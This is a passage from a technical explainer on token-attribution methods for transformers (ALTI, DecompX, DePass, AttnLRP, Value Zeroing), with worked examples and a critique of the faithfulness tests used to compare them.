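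The other reason is that a few dimensions have extreme values, and Euclidean length gives these too much weight because it squares them. In a vector with one value of 20 and 767 values of 1, the large value supplies 34% of the squared Euclidean length but only 2.5% of the Manhattan length.

### Which part of ALTI makes the difference?

Ferrando and colleagues tested these choices by deleting the tokens with the highest scores and measuring how much the probability of the predicted answer fell. The average fall over several deletion rates up to 50% is called comprehensiveness, and higher is better. The table shows BERT's results on short film reviews (SST-2), long ones (IMDB) and a task where the model chooses between singular and plural verbs.

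| Score within each layer | SST-2 | IMDB | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.273 |
| Closeness, ordinary (L2) distance | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.374 |
| Closeness, Manhattan (L1) distance | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

Most of the improvement comes from using closeness. Using Manhattan distance adds little in BERT but more in RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, where it raised comprehensiveness on IMDB from 0.203 to 0.266.

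The comparison puts length at some disadvantage, because Ferrando and colleagues measured it after only the first normalization, where GlobEnc's component study had found it nearly useless. GlobEnc itself, which includes both normalizations, scored 0.174 on SST-2 in their experiments. Measuring length halfway through the layer therefore explains some of the gap, but the change from length to closeness explains much more.

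Adding the second normalization to ALTI made almost no difference in ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. This result can be reconciled with the GlobEnc study because ALTI uses Manhattan distance, which limits the influence of extreme dimensions and leaves less distortion for the second normalization to correct. The result with Euclidean distance suggests that measuring closeness also helps by itself.

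ALTI leaves out the feed-forward networks and the classifier. Like rollout, it gives the same scores whichever answer one wants to explain.

### Cancellations that disappear between layers

Like rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI reduce each layer to a table of numbers before combining it with the next, so they miss any cancellation between contributions that travel by different routes.

Take a model with two layers, vectors of two numbers and three tokens, a, b and c. After the first layer, the hidden states at a and b are

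$$\begin{aligned} \text{at a:} \quad & \underbrace{(0,\, 2)}_{\text{from a}} + \underbrace{(2,\, 0)}_{\text{from c}} = (2,\, 2) \\ \text{at b:} \quad & \underbrace{(0,\, 2)}_{\text{from b}} + \underbrace{(2,\, 0)}_{\text{from c}} = (2,\, 2) \end{aligned}$$

In the second layer, position a keeps its own vector and adds the vector from b, after a value matrix has reversed the sign of its first number:

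$$(2,\, 2) + (-2,\, 2) = (0,\, 4)$$

The contribution of c arrives once as (2, 0) and once as (−2, 0), which add up to nothing. Tokens a and b supply (0, 2) each. But a method that sees only lengths finds that c makes up half of both first-layer states, and that the second layer takes equally from both:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths multiplied across the layers | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Vectors carried through both layers | 50% | 50% | 0% |

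The only token that contributes nothing to the final vector gets the highest score. ALTI is undefined for the second layer because both vectors are the same distance from (0, 4) as the zero vector is, so the formula divides zero by zero.

### DecompX: one vector for each input token

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this loss by carrying the vectors themselves through the model. They write every hidden state as a sum over the $n$ input tokens:

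$$e_i^l = \sum_{k=1}^{n} e_{i \leftarrow k}^l$$

The vector $e_{i \leftarrow k}^l$ is the part of the hidden state at position $i$ that comes from input token $k$. Before the first layer, the whole vector at position $i$ belongs to token $i$. Each attention step then multiplies the parts by the same weights and matrices as the complete vectors:

$$a_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{i,j}^h \; e_{j \leftarrow k} \, W_V^h W_O^h$$

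The residual connection adds $e_{i \leftarrow k}$ to $a_{i \leftarrow k}$ separately for each input token $k$. This addresses the objection that the context-mixing ratio treats the residual connection as unmixed when it carries an already mixed vector. If information from "Kristen" reached [MASK] in layer 3, the residual connection in layer 9 still passes it on in the share attributed to "Kristen", not the share attributed to [MASK].

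DecompX splits the normalizations as before. In the feed-forward network, it replaces the activation function at each input $S$ with the straight line through the origin and $(S, \text{GELU}(S))$. This multiplies each token's part of $S$ by $\text{GELU}(S)/S$, the same factor that Kobayashi and colleagues obtained from integrated gradients in 2023.

The model's learned constants, or biases, belong to no token. DecompX divides each bias vector $b$ among the tokens according to how strongly it aligns with their parts. If $z_k$ is the part of token $k$ just before the model adds $b$, the token gets the share

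$$\omega_k = \frac{|b \cdot z_k|}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} |b \cdot z_m|}$$

With a bias of (1, 0) and the parts (3, 1) and (−1, 1), the dot products are 3 and −1, so the shares are 75% and 25%. The second token gets its share even though its part points partly against the bias. Modarressi and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that the bias should go mainly to long, well-aligned vectors, but they say that other rules are possible.

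In a classification task, the classifier converts the final hidden state at [CLS] into one number per class. DecompX applies the same rules to the classifier, so each token gets a positive or negative amount for every class. The amounts for a class add up to the model's output for that class.

The method needs much more memory than the others. For a text of 58 tokens, one layer's hidden states contain 44,544 numbers, but their parts contain about 2.6 million, 58 times as many.

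### What contributes to DecompX's success?

Modarressi and colleagues removed one component of the method at a time, masked the highest-scoring tokens, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The table shows the average fall over different percentages of masked tokens. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. The last row is a version of GlobEnc that includes the feed-forward networks.

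| | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| Without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| Without feed-forward networks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward networks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |

The biases make almost no difference here, and three of the four scores are slightly higher without them. But in the example that Modarressi and colleagues give, leaving out the biases makes special tokens such as [SEP] look far too important. The test can't detect this because it never masks special tokens.

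Leaving out the classifier worsens the results most, but each token's score then has to be the length of its final vector, which omits the sign of the contribution as well as the information about the classes.

The paper concludes that carrying vectors works better than multiplying scores. The last two rows give the fairest comparison, since both end in a length and neither uses the classifier. Carrying vectors does better on three datasets, by 0.03 to 0.06, but worse on SST-2. Most of DecompX's large advantage over GlobEnc in this table therefore comes from following the parts into the classifier. Only vectors allow this, but it concerns the prediction more than the make-up of the hidden state. Modarressi and colleagues tested the division only as an explanation of classifications and did not use it to measure how much of each hidden state comes from its own token.

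### Following a single direction

Once a hidden state is a sum of vectors, one can also ask which tokens supplied a particular piece of information. If a direction $v$ represents some property, the parts divide the hidden state's value along it:

$$v \cdot e_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} v \cdot e_{i \leftarrow k}$$

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used this on decoder models. One example traced a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that responds to climate change, using a sentence about climate change and urban planning. At the token "change", the value was 15.7. "Climate" contributed 16.5 and "change" itself 0.6, with some negative contributions from other tokens. At "environmental", twenty positions later, the value was 7.5. "Climate" contributed 9.4, and the contribution of "environmental" itself was slightly negative.

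Hong and colleagues also tested whether such tracing is useful. They put a false statement before a factual question, which lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 57.5% to 10.2%. A trained classifier then marked the hidden states that looked untruthful. Masking the tokens at those positions, which assumes that each hidden state represents its own token, raised accuracy to 25.7%. Masking the same number of tokens, chosen because they contributed most to the marked states, raised it to 43.1%. Tracing did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset; the exceptions were Qwen2 models on multiple-choice questions.

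### Dividing the output of a nonlinear function

In Hong and colleagues' method, the parts add up exactly to the original hidden state, which they present as a strength. The exact sum is a useful check on the calculation, but it doesn't show that the division is right, because assigning the whole hidden state to the first token and nothing to the others would also give an exact sum.

The activation function shows how much freedom there is. DePass divides each neuron's output by a softmax over the parts of its input. In Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, the activation function becomes its tangent at the actual point, and whatever the tangent leaves over goes into a separate vector that collects all the biases. Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron's input. The input is then 1, and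 GELU turns it into 0.84. The three rules divide this output as follows:

| | Token with 3 | Token with −2 | Bias vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin (DecompX) | 2.52 | −1.68 | – |
| Tangent (Oh and Schuler) | 3.25 | −2.17 | −0.24 |
| Softmax (DePass) | 0.84 | 0.01 | – |

Each of the three rows adds up to 0.84. The first two rules give the same shares for ReLU, a simpler activation function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, because its tangent always passes through the origin. The softmax rule differs more fundamentally from the other two because it never gives two tokens shares with opposite signs.

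The choice of rule can matter a great deal. With Llama-2-7B and a set of factual prompts, Hong and colleagues masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores. The probability of the right answer fell by 80.8% with the softmax rule and by 59.4% when they divided each activation in proportion to the parts, much as DecompX does. It fell by 64.8% when they subtracted the smallest part before dividing in proportion.

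Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax rule is a heuristic. Since $\exp(0) = 1$, a token that adds nothing to a neuron's input still gets a share of its output. If one of 58 tokens supplied the whole input of 1, it would get less than 5% of the output and the other 57 would get the rest. The rule's success shows that it ranks important tokens well, but it could do so even if the amounts weren't meaningful.

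### Who gets the credit for an attention weight?

These divisions also treat attention weights as constants, although the weights depend on the tokens. Suppose information from "fixed" in "Kristen [MASK] fixed this chair" makes a head at [MASK] attend to the verb's subject, "Kristen". DecompX then attributes everything the head copies to "Kristen" and none of it to "fixed", even though "fixed" influenced where the head attended. Gradients include this effect, so they can disagree with a vector division even when both calculations are correct.

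*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of handling this in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that divide the model's output backwards, layer by layer. One version treats attention weights as constants. The other, AttnLRP, splits the credit for each product of a weight and a value equally between them. If a weight of 0.9 multiplies a value of 10, the first version credits the value with all 9, while AttnLRP credits the value with 4.5 and the weight with 4.5. AttnLRP then passes the weight's share back to the queries and keys that produced the weight.

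Dividing the score equally is as much a convention as giving all of it to the value, because neither factor produces anything without the other. AttnLRP's scores also don't add up exactly to the output, because its rule for the softmax doesn't preserve the total. Arras and colleagues compare the missing amount to a bias. Even in ordinary LRP, the tokens' scores add up to the output only if all the model's biases are zero, because part of the total is otherwise assigned to the biases.

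### Why the parts do not predict the effect of removal

With attention, the part of a hidden state assigned to a token generally doesn't equal the amount that would disappear if one removed the token, and approximations are only part of the reason. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, proved that a transformer without position vectors can't work like a sum of fixed token scores, except in trivial cases such as a constant output.

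The proof uses texts that repeat a single token. All copies have the same value vector $v$, and the attention weights sum to one, so the output of a head is the same for one copy as for twenty:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j v = v \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j = v$$

By induction, this also holds in every later layer. In a model that added up token scores, each additional copy would have to change the output by the same amount.

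This argument applies less strictly to BERT because of its special tokens and position vectors. If a head gives equal weight to [CLS] and to each copy of a word, one copy receives 1/2 of the attention, two receive 2/3 and three receive 3/4, so each added copy changes the output by less. Leemann and colleagues tested real models, with their position vectors, on artificial texts where ten words had fixed scores and the sum of the scores determined how likely each label was. When they repeated the word "perfect", the outputs of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 remained almost constant, while simple networks without attention learned the sum fairly well.

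As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues describe each token $t$ by two numbers, a value $v(t)$ and an importance $s(t)$, and combine them as an attention head would:

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s(t_j))}$$

Suppose "great" has a value of 2 and an importance of 1, while "film" has 0 for both. In "great film", the weight of "great" is 0.73 and the output is 1.46. An additive division assigns the whole output to "great" and nothing to "film". But removing "film" raises the output to 2, because "great" then receives all the weight. In tests that removed up to ten words from real reviews, the model that gives each word a value and an importance predicted the new outputs with up to 70% less error than the next best method.

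## What does removing a token's value vector show?

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposes Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero in one layer and measures how much the layer's output at another position changes. Deleting the word from the text would also make each attention head spread that word's attention weight over the other words, whereas Value Zeroing leaves the layer's attention weights unchanged. On sentences where one word determines the right answer, Value Zeroing was better than attention weights at finding that word. It measures how much a layer uses each token of the context, not how much of a hidden state comes from its own token.

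### The procedure

To score what position $j$ contributes to position $i$ in one layer, one first runs BERT normally and stores the hidden states that enter and leave the layer. One then runs the layer again on the same incoming hidden states, but with the value vector at $j$ set to zero in all twelve heads. The queries, keys and attention weights stay as they were. The score is the cosine distance between the original output at $i$ and the new one, written $e_i'^{\,\neg j}$:

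$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\left(e_i',\; e_i'^{\,\neg j}\right)$$

Setting the value vector to zero removes exactly $t_{i,j}$, the sum of everything that position $j$ adds to position $i$ through the heads. The rest of the layer then works with what remains:

$$u_i^{\neg j} = \text{LN}\left(a_i + e_i - t_{i,j}\right), \qquad e_i'^{\,\neg j} = \text{LN}\left(u_i^{\neg j} + \text{FFN}(u_i^{\neg j})\right)$$

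In the earlier example, a position's own part is (4, 0, −4). If a single other token adds (0, 2, −2), the sum is (4, 2, −6) with that token and (4, 0, −4) without it. If we ignore the learned weights and the feed-forward network, the cosine distance between these two vectors is about 0.055.

Norm-based scores start from the same vector $t_{i,j}$ but measure its length, so they can disagree with Value Zeroing. If the other token adds (2, 0, −2) instead, the sum is (6, 0, −6), which is a longer version of the position's own part. Normalization removes the difference in length, so the layer's output is the same with or without the token, and Value Zeroing gives the token a score of zero. Measured by length, the token supplies a third of the sum. *Harmonic Circuit* (2026), which studies models of written music, uses a related score that measures how much the sum of a vector's absolute values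 falls when a token's contribution is removed. That score is 4 for both (0, 2, −2) and (2, 0, −2).

The layer itself processes the altered vector, so Value Zeroing's score includes the effect of the feed-forward network without any approximation. GlobEnc and DecompX can't do this because, unlike Value Zeroing, they have to divide the network's output among the tokens. However, Value Zeroing's scores are not parts of the hidden state and don't add up to it.

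Cosine distance also gives disproportionate weight to large contributions. Suppose a position's own part has length 1, two other tokens add vectors of length 0.2 and 0.1, and all three vectors are at right angles to each other. Measured by length, the first of the two tokens contributes twice as much as the second, but removing it produces a cosine distance about four times as large, because for small changes the distance grows with the square of the length.

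In the code for *Quantifying Context-Mixing in Speech Transformers*, an Interspeech tutorial (Mohebbi, 2025), every layer starts from the original hidden states, so a change in one layer does not affect the next. The code then divides the scores at each position by their sum. A text of 58 tokens needs 58 extra runs of each layer, which takes about as much computation as running the whole model 58 times but far less than Hidden Token Attribution.

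### Why the input vector stays in place

Deleting the whole hidden state at position $j$ before the layer would also remove the key computed from it, so every other position would distribute its attention differently. Suppose a head gives "great" a weight of 0.6, "liked" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. Without "great", the softmax raises the weight of "liked" to 0.75. With Value Zeroing, "liked" keeps its weight of 0.3, and the 0.6 for "great" multiplies a zero vector.

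In a blog post titled *value zeroing*, Mohebbi, the method's first author, uses a review that calls a film "great" and adds that the reviewer "really liked it" to illustrate the problem. In an experiment by Madsen, a classifier attended mostly to "great", but its confidence stayed the same when [MASK] replaced the word. Mohebbi attributes this to the attention moving to "liked" once "great" was gone. On this explanation, the unchanged confidence is little evidence of how the model processed the original text, or that its attention weights were misleading.

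*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), a study of copying in language models, tests the two interventions separately. It either removes only what an earlier passage contributes to the heads' output or blocks attention to that passage altogether. Blocking attention shifts it to other tokens, so a difference between the two results would show how much of the effect depends on that shift.

Value Zeroing leaves the attention weights unchanged, so it misses any influence a token has through them. Like DecompX, it doesn't count how "fixed" helps a head at [MASK] to find "Kristen". Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, criticize information flow routes, another method that follows what positions add to each other, for covering only value vectors and for giving scores without a sign. Both criticisms also apply to Value Zeroing. Its scores are cosine distances, which are never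 negative, so a token that moves [MASK] towards "has" and one that moves it towards "have" can get the same score.

How much the first omission matters probably depends on the task. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how a language model combines several tokens into a word. In the model's first attention layer, value vectors carried almost the entire effect of the word's first token, and swapping queries, keys or attention patterns changed very little. Value Zeroing would miss almost none of the token's effect there. The omission may matter more for a head that has to find the subject of a verb.

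### Grammatical agreement

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested the method on 4,276 BLiMP sentences like "Kristen [MASK] fixed this chair", in which only one cue word determines the form of the masked word. BERT chose the right form in 96% of them before further training on the task and in 99% afterwards, so it must be using the cue.

Value Zeroing was best at giving the cue a large share of the scores at [MASK]. The researchers also tested whether the share each measure gave the cue in each layer correlated with how well the classifiers predicted singular or plural from the hidden state at [MASK]. They reasoned that a correct measure should give the cue more weight in layers where its information is easier to find at [MASK]. The table gives the correlation across the layers of BERT before further training.

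| Measure | Correlation with the classifiers' success |
|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 |
| Vector lengths in the attention heads | 0.52 |
| Attention weights | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | −0.96 |

The negative value for gradients doesn't mean that they are wrong. Gradient times input measures how much the model's answer still depends on the hidden state at "Kristen" in a given layer. In the lower layers, the answer depends on this state heavily, because [MASK] has yet to receive the information. Once the heads have moved the information to [MASK], the state at "Kristen" no longer matters, and after the last layer it has no effect on the answer. The cue's gradient score therefore falls with depth, while the classifiers, which measure the information already at [MASK], get better.

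The difference between 0.65 and 0.52 is weak evidence for Value Zeroing over vector lengths. BERT-base has only twelve layers. With twelve independent points, a correlation of 0.65 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9, and neighbouring layers are not independent, which makes the estimate even less certain. The gap to raw attention is larger, and the test of cue shares supports the same ranking.

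The comparison also has a design problem, because Value Zeroing measures what one layer adds, while the classifiers measure everything that has accumulated at [MASK] so far. Suppose layer 4 moved all the information from "Kristen" to [MASK] in one step. A perfect measure of mixing would give the cue a high score only in layer 4, but the classifiers would succeed from layer 4 to layer 12, so the correlation would be only 0.17. A fairer comparison would be between each layer's score and the classifiers' improvement over the layer below.

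Information can also reach [MASK] indirectly. If one layer moves the grammatical number of "Kristen" to "fixed" and a later layer moves it from there to [MASK], Value Zeroing correctly attributes the later contribution to the position of "fixed", but the test of cue shares counts this as a mistake. A low cue share in one layer therefore can't show that a measure has failed, although a measure that doesn't identify the cue in any layer is hard to defend.

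### French words that sound alike

*Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* applied the method to speech recognition. In French, "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, but the articles before them, "le" and "les", sound different. A speech recognition model therefore needs the article to spell the noun correctly. The researchers used 1,000 recordings from a public collection, all of which the models had transcribed correctly. In 720 of them, the spelling of a noun depended on an article or another determiner, and most of the others had a pronoun and a verb.

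Speech models cut a recording into short frames, about 19 to a word in this experiment. The researchers set the value vectors of all the cue word's frames to zero at once and averaged the changes over the frames of the target word. (The paper's formula gives the cosine itself as the score, but the code in Mohebbi's tutorial uses the cosine distance.)

The results differed between the encoder-only model, XLSR-53, and the encoder-decoder model, Whisper. XLSR-53 took in the spoken cue mostly in its middle layers, especially layers 10, 12 and 15 of 24. Classifiers distinguishing singular from plural also improved suddenly around layer 10. In Whisper, the encoder processes the sound and the decoder writes the text. In most of the encoder's layers, the cue contributed hardly more than in a model with random weights. The decoder instead relied on the article it had already written.

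The results of changing the input itself were consistent with this. Silencing the article in the recording made the encoder-only models much less confident about the noun but had little effect on Whisper. Replacing the written article with an unknown token while leaving the sound intact sharply reduced Whisper's confidence. Without this second result, the first could be explained by Whisper using both versions of the article and relying on the written one when the spoken one was silenced.

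Vector lengths gave largely the same results as Value Zeroing, though Value Zeroing attributed more to the written cue. Attention weights were nearly uniform and revealed little. As in BERT, most of the improvement over raw attention seems to come from the value vectors, and running the rest of the layer adds less.

### Several cues for one pronoun

BLiMP sentences and French homophones have one cue each, but ordinary texts often repeat the same information. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) tested how BERT and GPT-2 predict the last pronoun in short Wikipedia biographies. In a text about the actor Ron Masak, for example, the first name, the last name, "actor" and "He" all counted as cues for "his". The test set had 287 texts for each number of cues from two to six, and the analysis covered only texts in which the model chose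 the right pronoun.

According to Value Zeroing, the first cues contributed most in BERT, starting in its middle layers. After further training on the task, the very first cue dominated. In GPT-2, the last cues contributed most and the first one least. Amirzadeh and colleagues checked whether names were the reason by removing last names and replacing first names with "he" or "she", but the pattern stayed the same. The first cue in a biography is usually the subject of the opening sentence, even after this replacement, so BERT may rely more on subjects than on early words as such.

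Amirzadeh and colleagues then tested whether the models' answers depended on the same cues. They rewrote each text for the opposite gender, so that "actor" became "actress" and "He" became "She", and stored the value vectors. They ran the original text again with one token's value vector in one layer replaced by its counterpart from the rewritten text, and recorded the fall in the probability of the correct pronoun:

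$$p(y) - p^{\neg j}(y)$$

The results mostly matched those of Value Zeroing. Replacing the vector at the first cue had the largest effect in BERT, and later cues mattered more in GPT-2. But in texts with only two cues, the first mattered more in GPT-2 too. The second cue in those texts is the last name, which by itself gives little information about gender.

This is the best evidence that Value Zeroing finds contributions the model uses, because the second experiment measures the model's answer and inserts realistic vectors instead of zeros. But both experiments measure the contributions of positions, whose hidden states can contain information from other tokens. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at "He" may already contain gender information from "Ron". If attention heads later take this information from "He", both methods attribute it to "He". The finding that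 GPT-2 relies on the last cue therefore doesn't rule out that much of the information came from the earlier name. The finding also comes from comparing one encoder with one decoder, which is weak evidence of a general difference between the two designs.

### The token's own share

Value Zeroing can't show how much of the hidden state at "dog" comes from "dog". Setting the value vector at "dog" to zero removes only the attention heads' contribution from that position to the output at "dog". The residual connection still adds the input vector at "dog" in full. The score $C_{i,i}$ therefore measures the effect of a position's attention to itself, which is usually a small part of what the position keeps from its input vector.

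This choice is deliberate. It avoids the error of treating the residual connection as unmixed, but leaves the largest part of the vector without a score.

Dividing the scores by their sum also removes information about how much mixing occurred. Distances of 0.002 and 0.001 in one layer become 67% and 33%, and so do distances of 0.2 and 0.1 in another, although the hidden state changed far more in the second case. Mohebbi's blog post describes mixing across RoBERTa's layers for a sentence about winning or losing a game, with the second verb masked. The first two layers mix neighbouring words, and layers 4 to 7 connect matching words in the two halves, such as "win" and the masked verb. In layers 9 to 11, most positions draw on "win" and "or". In the last layer, nearly all the weight is on each position itself, which Mohebbi interprets as hardly any mixing. If these scores also sum to one,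 they show only that other positions matter less than the position's own value vector. The distances before division would show how much the layer mixed in.

### Is a zero vector realistic?

Mohebbi argues in the tutorial that zeroing only the value vector avoids giving the model inputs unlike its training data. The argument holds for the attention weights, but less clearly for the head's output, which is normally an average of value vectors with weights that sum to one. If the removed token has weight $\alpha_j$, the remaining weights sum to $1 - \alpha_j$.

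The missing weight matters if the value vectors have a common part. Suppose every value vector in a head contains (5, 0), and token $j$ adds (0, 1), so its value vector is (5, 1). With an attention weight of 0.2, zeroing this vector moves the head's output by $0.2 \times \sqrt{26} \approx 1.02$, while replacing it with the common vector (5, 0) moves the output by only 0.2. Most of the change from zeroing therefore comes from losing the part that all tokens share, and even a token whose value vector was exactly (5, 0) would get a nonzero score. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found a slight common direction in decoders, but the size of the effect in BERT is unknown.

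Many of BERT's heads attend mostly to [SEP] and so output short vectors that add almost nothing. For these heads, replacing a word's value vector with zeros probably leaves the output close to normal. One could test this by comparing zeros with average value vectors, or with vectors from another text, which Amirzadeh and colleagues used.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) isolates the contribution of a group of tokens, such as the negation in a sentence, by keeping only that group's value vectors instead of removing them, and leaving the attention weights unchanged. It then exchanges this contribution between two versions of a prompt. Because the two prompts have different attention weights, the paper notes that the effect of the exchange can come from the vectors, from a change in the attention to these tokens, or from both. Value Zeroing doesn't have this ambiguity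 because it compares a text only with itself.

### Redundant tokens

Like blank-out scores, Value Zeroing can understate the contribution of tokens that supply the same information. Suppose a position's own part is (1, 0) and a cue adds (0, 1). Removing the cue changes the sum from (1, 1) to (1, 0), a cosine distance of 0.29. If a second cue adds the same vector, the sum is (1, 2), and removing either cue leaves (1, 1), a distance of only 0.05. Removing both gives a distance of 0.55, about eleven times as large.

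Each cue thus looks much less important when there are two, although together they change the vector more than one cue did alone. Amirzadeh and colleagues' texts have up to six cues. Their comparison of early and late cues may still be sound, because redundancy lowers all the cues' scores. But redundancy makes it less reliable to compare cues with other words, or texts with different numbers of cues.

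Joint effects also occur among attention heads. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, inserting the output of one head closed 17% of the gap between two runs of the model, and inserting the outputs of two other heads together closed 7%. Inserting all three closed 39%, far more than the sum of 24%. The usual way to measure joint effects among tokens is to remove groups of tokens as well as single ones, but the number of groups doubles with every added token.

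### Combining the layers

Each Value Zeroing score describes one layer. To estimate how much each input token contributes to a hidden state in an upper layer, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* multiplies the layers' score matrices, as attention rollout does, and compares the results with blank-out scores.

Rollout requires scores that add up like shares of a total, but cosine distances aren't additive. In the example with two cues, the distances from removing each cue's value vector separately add up to 0.10, while removing both together gives a distance of 0.55. Multiplying scores across layers also misses cancellation between routes, as it does for GlobEnc and ALTI.

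Value Zeroing gives no score to the residual connection, and this omission matters more when its tables are multiplied across layers. Suppose that removing any one of four value vectors, including the position's own, moves the output by the same distance, 0.001. The table then gives each position 25%, even though each removal barely changes the output. Multiplying such tables over twelve layers gives the direct path from a token to its own final hidden state a weight of $0.25^{12}$, or about 0.000006%. Adding an identity matrix would correct this only with the right share for the residual connection, which Value Zeroing doesn't provide.

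One could avoid the multiplication by zeroing a value vector in layer 3, for example, running layers 4 to 12 on the altered hidden states, and measuring the distance between the original and altered final hidden states. The attention weights in the later layers would also change unless they were held at their original values. This would measure how one position in one layer affects the final hidden state, but above the first layer that position already holds information from several words.

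## How can the measures be tested against each other?

Nobody knows how much each token contributes to a hidden state in a trained BERT, so researchers can't check a measure against known correct answers. They use a substitute in each study, such as the fall in probability after deleting a word or the size of a gradient, and the ranking of the measures changes with the substitute. Attention rollout ranks last or near last in most of these tests on BERT. ALTI, DecompX and Value Zeroing each ranked first in the paper that introduced them, but none ranks first in every comparison.

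### Deleting words in order of score

Most tests of faithfulness, the degree to which scores reflect what the model actually computes, rely on deletion. If a measure finds the tokens that matter, deleting its highest-scoring tokens should change the prediction. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the probability of the predicted class when one deletes these tokens, and sufficiency is the average fall when one keeps only them. Let $p(x)$ be the probability given the full text, $r_k$ the highest-scoring $k$ percent of its tokens and $B$ the set of percentages. Ferrando and colleagues then define the two scores as

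$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|B|+1} \sum_{k \in B} \left[ p(x) - p(x \setminus r_k) \right]$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{|B|+1} \sum_{k \in B} \left[ p(x) - p(r_k) \right]$$

A good measure has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The percentages were 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Deleting 0% of the tokens changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is the sum of four falls divided by six and can't exceed 0.67.

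Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can disagree. Suppose a review calls a film "great" and "amusing", and either word is enough for a positive classification. A measure that ranks "great" first and "amusing" last scores well on sufficiency, because "great" alone preserves the prediction, but badly on comprehensiveness, because deleting "great" leaves "amusing", which also preserves it.

The table gives the results for BERT on SST-2, long business reviews (Yelp) and verb number. Each cell shows comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

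| | SST-2 | Yelp | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.255 / 0.022 | 0.372 / 0.088 |
| Integrated gradients (length) | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| Gradient (length) | 0.204 / 0.076 | 0.083 / 0.101 | 0.284 / 0.145 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| Attention rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.108 / 0.292 |

ALTI's lead is largest on the long Yelp reviews. Another table in the same paper gives 0.221 instead of 0.255 for Yelp, which would still be the best result. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, so it's unclear whether rollout's 0.074 on SST-2 is better than chance.

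Ferrando and colleagues cite earlier work in which these two scores distinguished faithful explanations from random ones better than other tests did. They also cite evidence that deletion tests favour methods that also alter the text. ALTI doesn't alter the text, so this bias can't explain its lead.

### Consistency across training seeds

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether a measure gives similar scores for similar models. They took ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights and trained each further on SST-2. These models make nearly the same predictions, so one might expect a measure to give nearly the same scores for each.

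ALTI was more consistent across ten models than the gradient methods by two measures. The first was the Jaccard similarity between the highest-scoring 25% of tokens for each pair of models, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. In a review of 20 tokens, for example, each set has five tokens, and if three are the same, the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. The second was the rank correlation between the two models' scores for all tokens.

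Consistency is weak evidence of faithfulness. Two models can reach the same answer by relying on different words, and a faithful measure should then give different scores for each. A useless measure can also be perfectly consistent, such as one that always ranks tokens by their position in the text.

Rollout shows this problem in vision models. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), rollout was highly stable on a Vision Transformer, with an instability score of 0.09, compared with 17.18 for Grad-CAM++, a gradient-based method. But rollout's maps were nearly flat, and its two faithfulness scores were slightly negative (−0.02 and −0.12, where higher is better).

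### Blank-out scores on grammatical agreement

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* compares each measure's scores for the whole model with blank-out scores, using the [MASK] position in its BLiMP sentences. The table gives the average rank correlation for BERT before and after further training on the task. DeepLift, a method related to integrated gradients, compares each activation with its value for a baseline input.

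| | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Vector lengths in the attention heads | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| DeepLift | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Attention rollout | −0.10 | −0.07 |

Even the best of these correlations looks low, but that may be partly due to the sentences. When one word decides the answer, blanking out any other word has little effect, and the order of those other words may be mostly noise. Suppose a measure always puts the cue first, as the blank-out scores do, and ranks the other $n - 1$ tokens at random. Its average correlation is

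$$\rho = 1 - \frac{n-2}{n+1} = \frac{3}{n+1}$$

"Kristen [MASK] fixed this chair." has eight tokens, counting the full stop, [CLS] and [SEP], so the measure would score only 0.33 despite finding the cue every time. Value Zeroing's 0.31 could therefore mean that it nearly always finds the cue, or that it loosely matches the ranking of all the words. Reporting the cue's average rank would distinguish the two.

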